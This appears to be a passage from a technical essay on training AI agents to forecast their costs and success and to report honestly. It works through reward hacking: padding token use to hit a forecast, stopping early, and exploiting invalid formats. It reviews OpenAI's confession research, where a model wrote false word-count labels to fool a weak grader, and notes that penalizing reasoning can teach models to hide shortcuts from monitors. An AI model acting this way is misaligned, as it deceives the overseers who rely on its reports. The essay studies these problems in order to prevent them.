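A separate experiment with recorded runs found larger gains, but they are partly misleading. In the household simulation, training raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68, but a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.79. Long runs fail more often, so an agent can appear to foresee failure by noticing that it has been working for a while. After Hathidara adjusted for this, the trained agent's AUROC was 0.63 and the untrained agent's was 0.53. The adjustment affected the shop results much less, leaving an AUROC of 0.81. None of these studies trained a large model to forecast a day's programming, so it is unclear how much the method would help with the online-shop job.

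### A reward for accurate cost forecasts

Damani and colleagues' argument covers success but not cost. A scoring rule for cost can create a different problem. The following extension doesn't come from any of these papers.

An agent can make a forecast of failure come true by failing on purpose, or a token forecast come true by continuing to work after it has finished. Suppose a developer deducts *k* points for each token of forecast error and *m* points for each token the agent uses. If the agent finishes below its forecast, each extra token it uses, up to the forecast, recovers *k* points and loses *m*. The agent therefore scores higher by padding its usage up to the forecast whenever *k* is greater than *m*.

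Suppose subagent B forecasts 90,000 tokens and finishes after 60,000. The table gives its deductions, with both rates stated per thousand tokens.

| Rates | B stops at 60,000 | B continues to 90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 2, *m* = 1 | 60 for use + 60 for error = 120 | 90 for use + 0 for error = 90 |
| *k* = 0.5, *m* = 1 | 60 for use + 15 for error = 75 | 90 for use + 0 for error = 90 |

If B wastes 30,000 tokens, it gains 30 points with the first pair of rates, and its forecast is recorded as perfect. With the second pair, it loses 15 points.

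A high *k* also distorts the forecast. If *k* is below *m*, an agent that never wastes tokens does best by forecasting its median usage, the amount it has an even chance of exceeding. If *k* is above *m*, the agent can waste tokens to reach a forecast that was too high, so a high forecast is less risky than a low one. Raising the forecast by one token loses the agent *m* if the task turns out to need less, and saves it *k* if the task needs more. The best forecast is then the amount the agent has only an *m*/(*m* + *k*) chance of exceeding. When *k* is twice *m*, that chance is one in three. The forecasts would closely match usage, but the developer would get inflated figures for both.

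Keeping *k* below *m* prevents this, as does the Soviet bonus, which rewards every unused token. Neither keeps an agent from skipping tests or stopping early once it has passed its forecast, when every token it doesn't use saves it *k* + *m*. With the second pair of rates, an agent that forecast 90,000 tokens but needs 126,000 would save 54 points by stopping at its forecast. Completing the task has to be worth more than that, and the grader has to detect when the agent hasn't completed it.

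The cleanest solution is to train the forecast on completed runs. If one copy of the subagent makes the forecast and another does the work without knowing the forecast or sharing the forecaster's reward, neither can gain by making the work fit the forecast.

### Training an agent to forecast its remaining budget

Lin and colleagues used recorded runs in this way to train models to forecast remaining costs for BAGEN. As before, the model gave a range or called the task impossible. On a successful run, "impossible" earned no reward, and a range earned one only if it contained the actual remaining cost, with narrower ranges earning more.

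Lin and colleagues began with supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate correct examples. Before training, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model was 25.5% accurate at judging whether a box-pushing puzzle was still solvable. Supervised training alone raised this to about 90%. They conclude that the model already had the ability and mainly needed to learn how to express it.

The 90% accuracy figure alone doesn't show how well the trained model distinguished successful runs from failed ones. The much larger Qwen3-235B solved only 7% of these puzzles, so a forecaster that always answered "impossible" would be correct for about 93% of that model's runs. The trained model did more than that, also giving correct ranges for many of the successful runs.

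Cost ranges improved less. Before training, 10.5% of the model's ranges contained the actual remaining cost. After supervised training, that share depended on how wide the ranges in the training examples were. It was 26% with narrow example ranges, 47% with ranges 100 tokens wide, and more than 90% with ranges 1,000 tokens wide. But at 1,000 tokens, the midpoints of the model's ranges were typically off by 170%, which makes the ranges nearly useless for planning.

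Adding reinforcement learning after the supervised training left coverage at 47%, so more than half the ranges still missed the actual value. It may have made the forecasts more precise, since the typical midpoint error was 28%, compared with 49% for the supervised model with the same coverage.

Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage collapsed. The model either called every task impossible or exploited the reward by answering in an invalid format. When a model rarely produces a good range by chance, reinforcement learning has few good ranges to reward, so the model drifts toward whichever of its existing behaviors scores best.

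The limit of 47% applies to the puzzle. After similar training on other tasks, ranges contained the actual cost 57% of the time for document searches and 79% for spending in the simulated warehouse. On software problems, the trained model produced no correct ranges, and it was right only 29% of the time about whether the problem was still solvable. A model trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of its reward. A developer should therefore train a subagent on the kind of work it will do. For programming, a statistical predictor based on past runs still looks safer.

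### A second report rewarded only for honesty

All of these rewards depend on someone knowing the outcome, and for many completion reports nobody does. The same score also often has to cover both the quality of the work and the honesty of the report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to score the two separately. After the model answers, it is prompted to write a report called a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

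A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score has no effect on the reward for the answer. If the model cheated on a test and the grader scoring the answer missed it, the model keeps that reward and earns another by admitting what it did. This removes the conflict in B's training above, where B could earn a point by making a false claim but not by making an admission.

The model could also try to fool the second grader, which judges its confession. In a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honesty to be easier. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick is the better choice. When the model writes its confession, a denial might also have a 50% chance of convincing the grader. But the model can show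 exactly where the trick is, and if the grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing is the better choice.

The same reasoning applies to a review of files. If B admits that it never opened the three oldest order files, a grader can confirm this by looking up three file names in the log, whereas confirming a claim that B checked everything requires looking up all 12. After an admission, the grader also knows where to look for the fault, which it would have to find on its own if B denied it.

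OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write texts whose sentences had set word counts, such as alternating between 12 and 18 words. It learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its length, and the grader became worse at noticing violations as training went on. The same grader also graded the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its violations. In one example, it labeled its sentences with the required numbers and then confessed that it had not met the requirement.

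This is good evidence for the argument, but word counts are an especially favorable case. The model could tell that it had not counted, and once it reported this, a grader had only one sentence to check. An agent that has reviewed 500 files may not be able to identify which ones it skipped.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where it followed instructions. If it broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

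Almost all the failures occurred when the model was confused, because the instructions were ambiguous or it didn't realize it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues also found that it confessed less reliably to violations caused by confusion than to intentional ones. So B might confess that it skipped three files, but it wouldn't report that those files recorded amounts in dollars, because it didn't know. A confession also covers only what the developer thought to ask about.

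Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later training run. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference. When it had behaved badly, it was more likely after training to say clearly that it had failed to meet a requirement. Before training, it had often said it was unsure. The result was reversed in one test, where models had a reason to do badly on purpose. In that test, the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why.

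Training for confessions doesn't require anyone to know whether the model broke an instruction, so a developer could include it in all of a model's ordinary training tasks. OpenAI calls its experiments a small-scale proof of concept. The experiments also don't show whether confessions would fix the gap that OverclaimBench found, since Smyth and colleagues judged the agents' ordinary reports. An orchestrator could ask for both an ordinary report and a confession and compare them. But if its developer later trained subagents on records in which a confession had lost them work, the training would again penalize honest confessions.

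### When training penalizes disclosure

A model can also reveal a shortcut in the reasoning it writes before its answer. Barak and colleagues note that developers reward confessions for honesty, while written reasoning faces no pressure except to be useful for the task. Because of this, a monitor can learn from the reasoning, but penalizing what it contains can do harm, since the model can avoid the penalty by either giving up shortcuts or just not writing about them.

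In the second case, a monitor would flag fewer shortcuts even though the model took as many as before. This should affect confessions less, because they don't seem to depend on written reasoning. OpenAI found that they still worked when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer.
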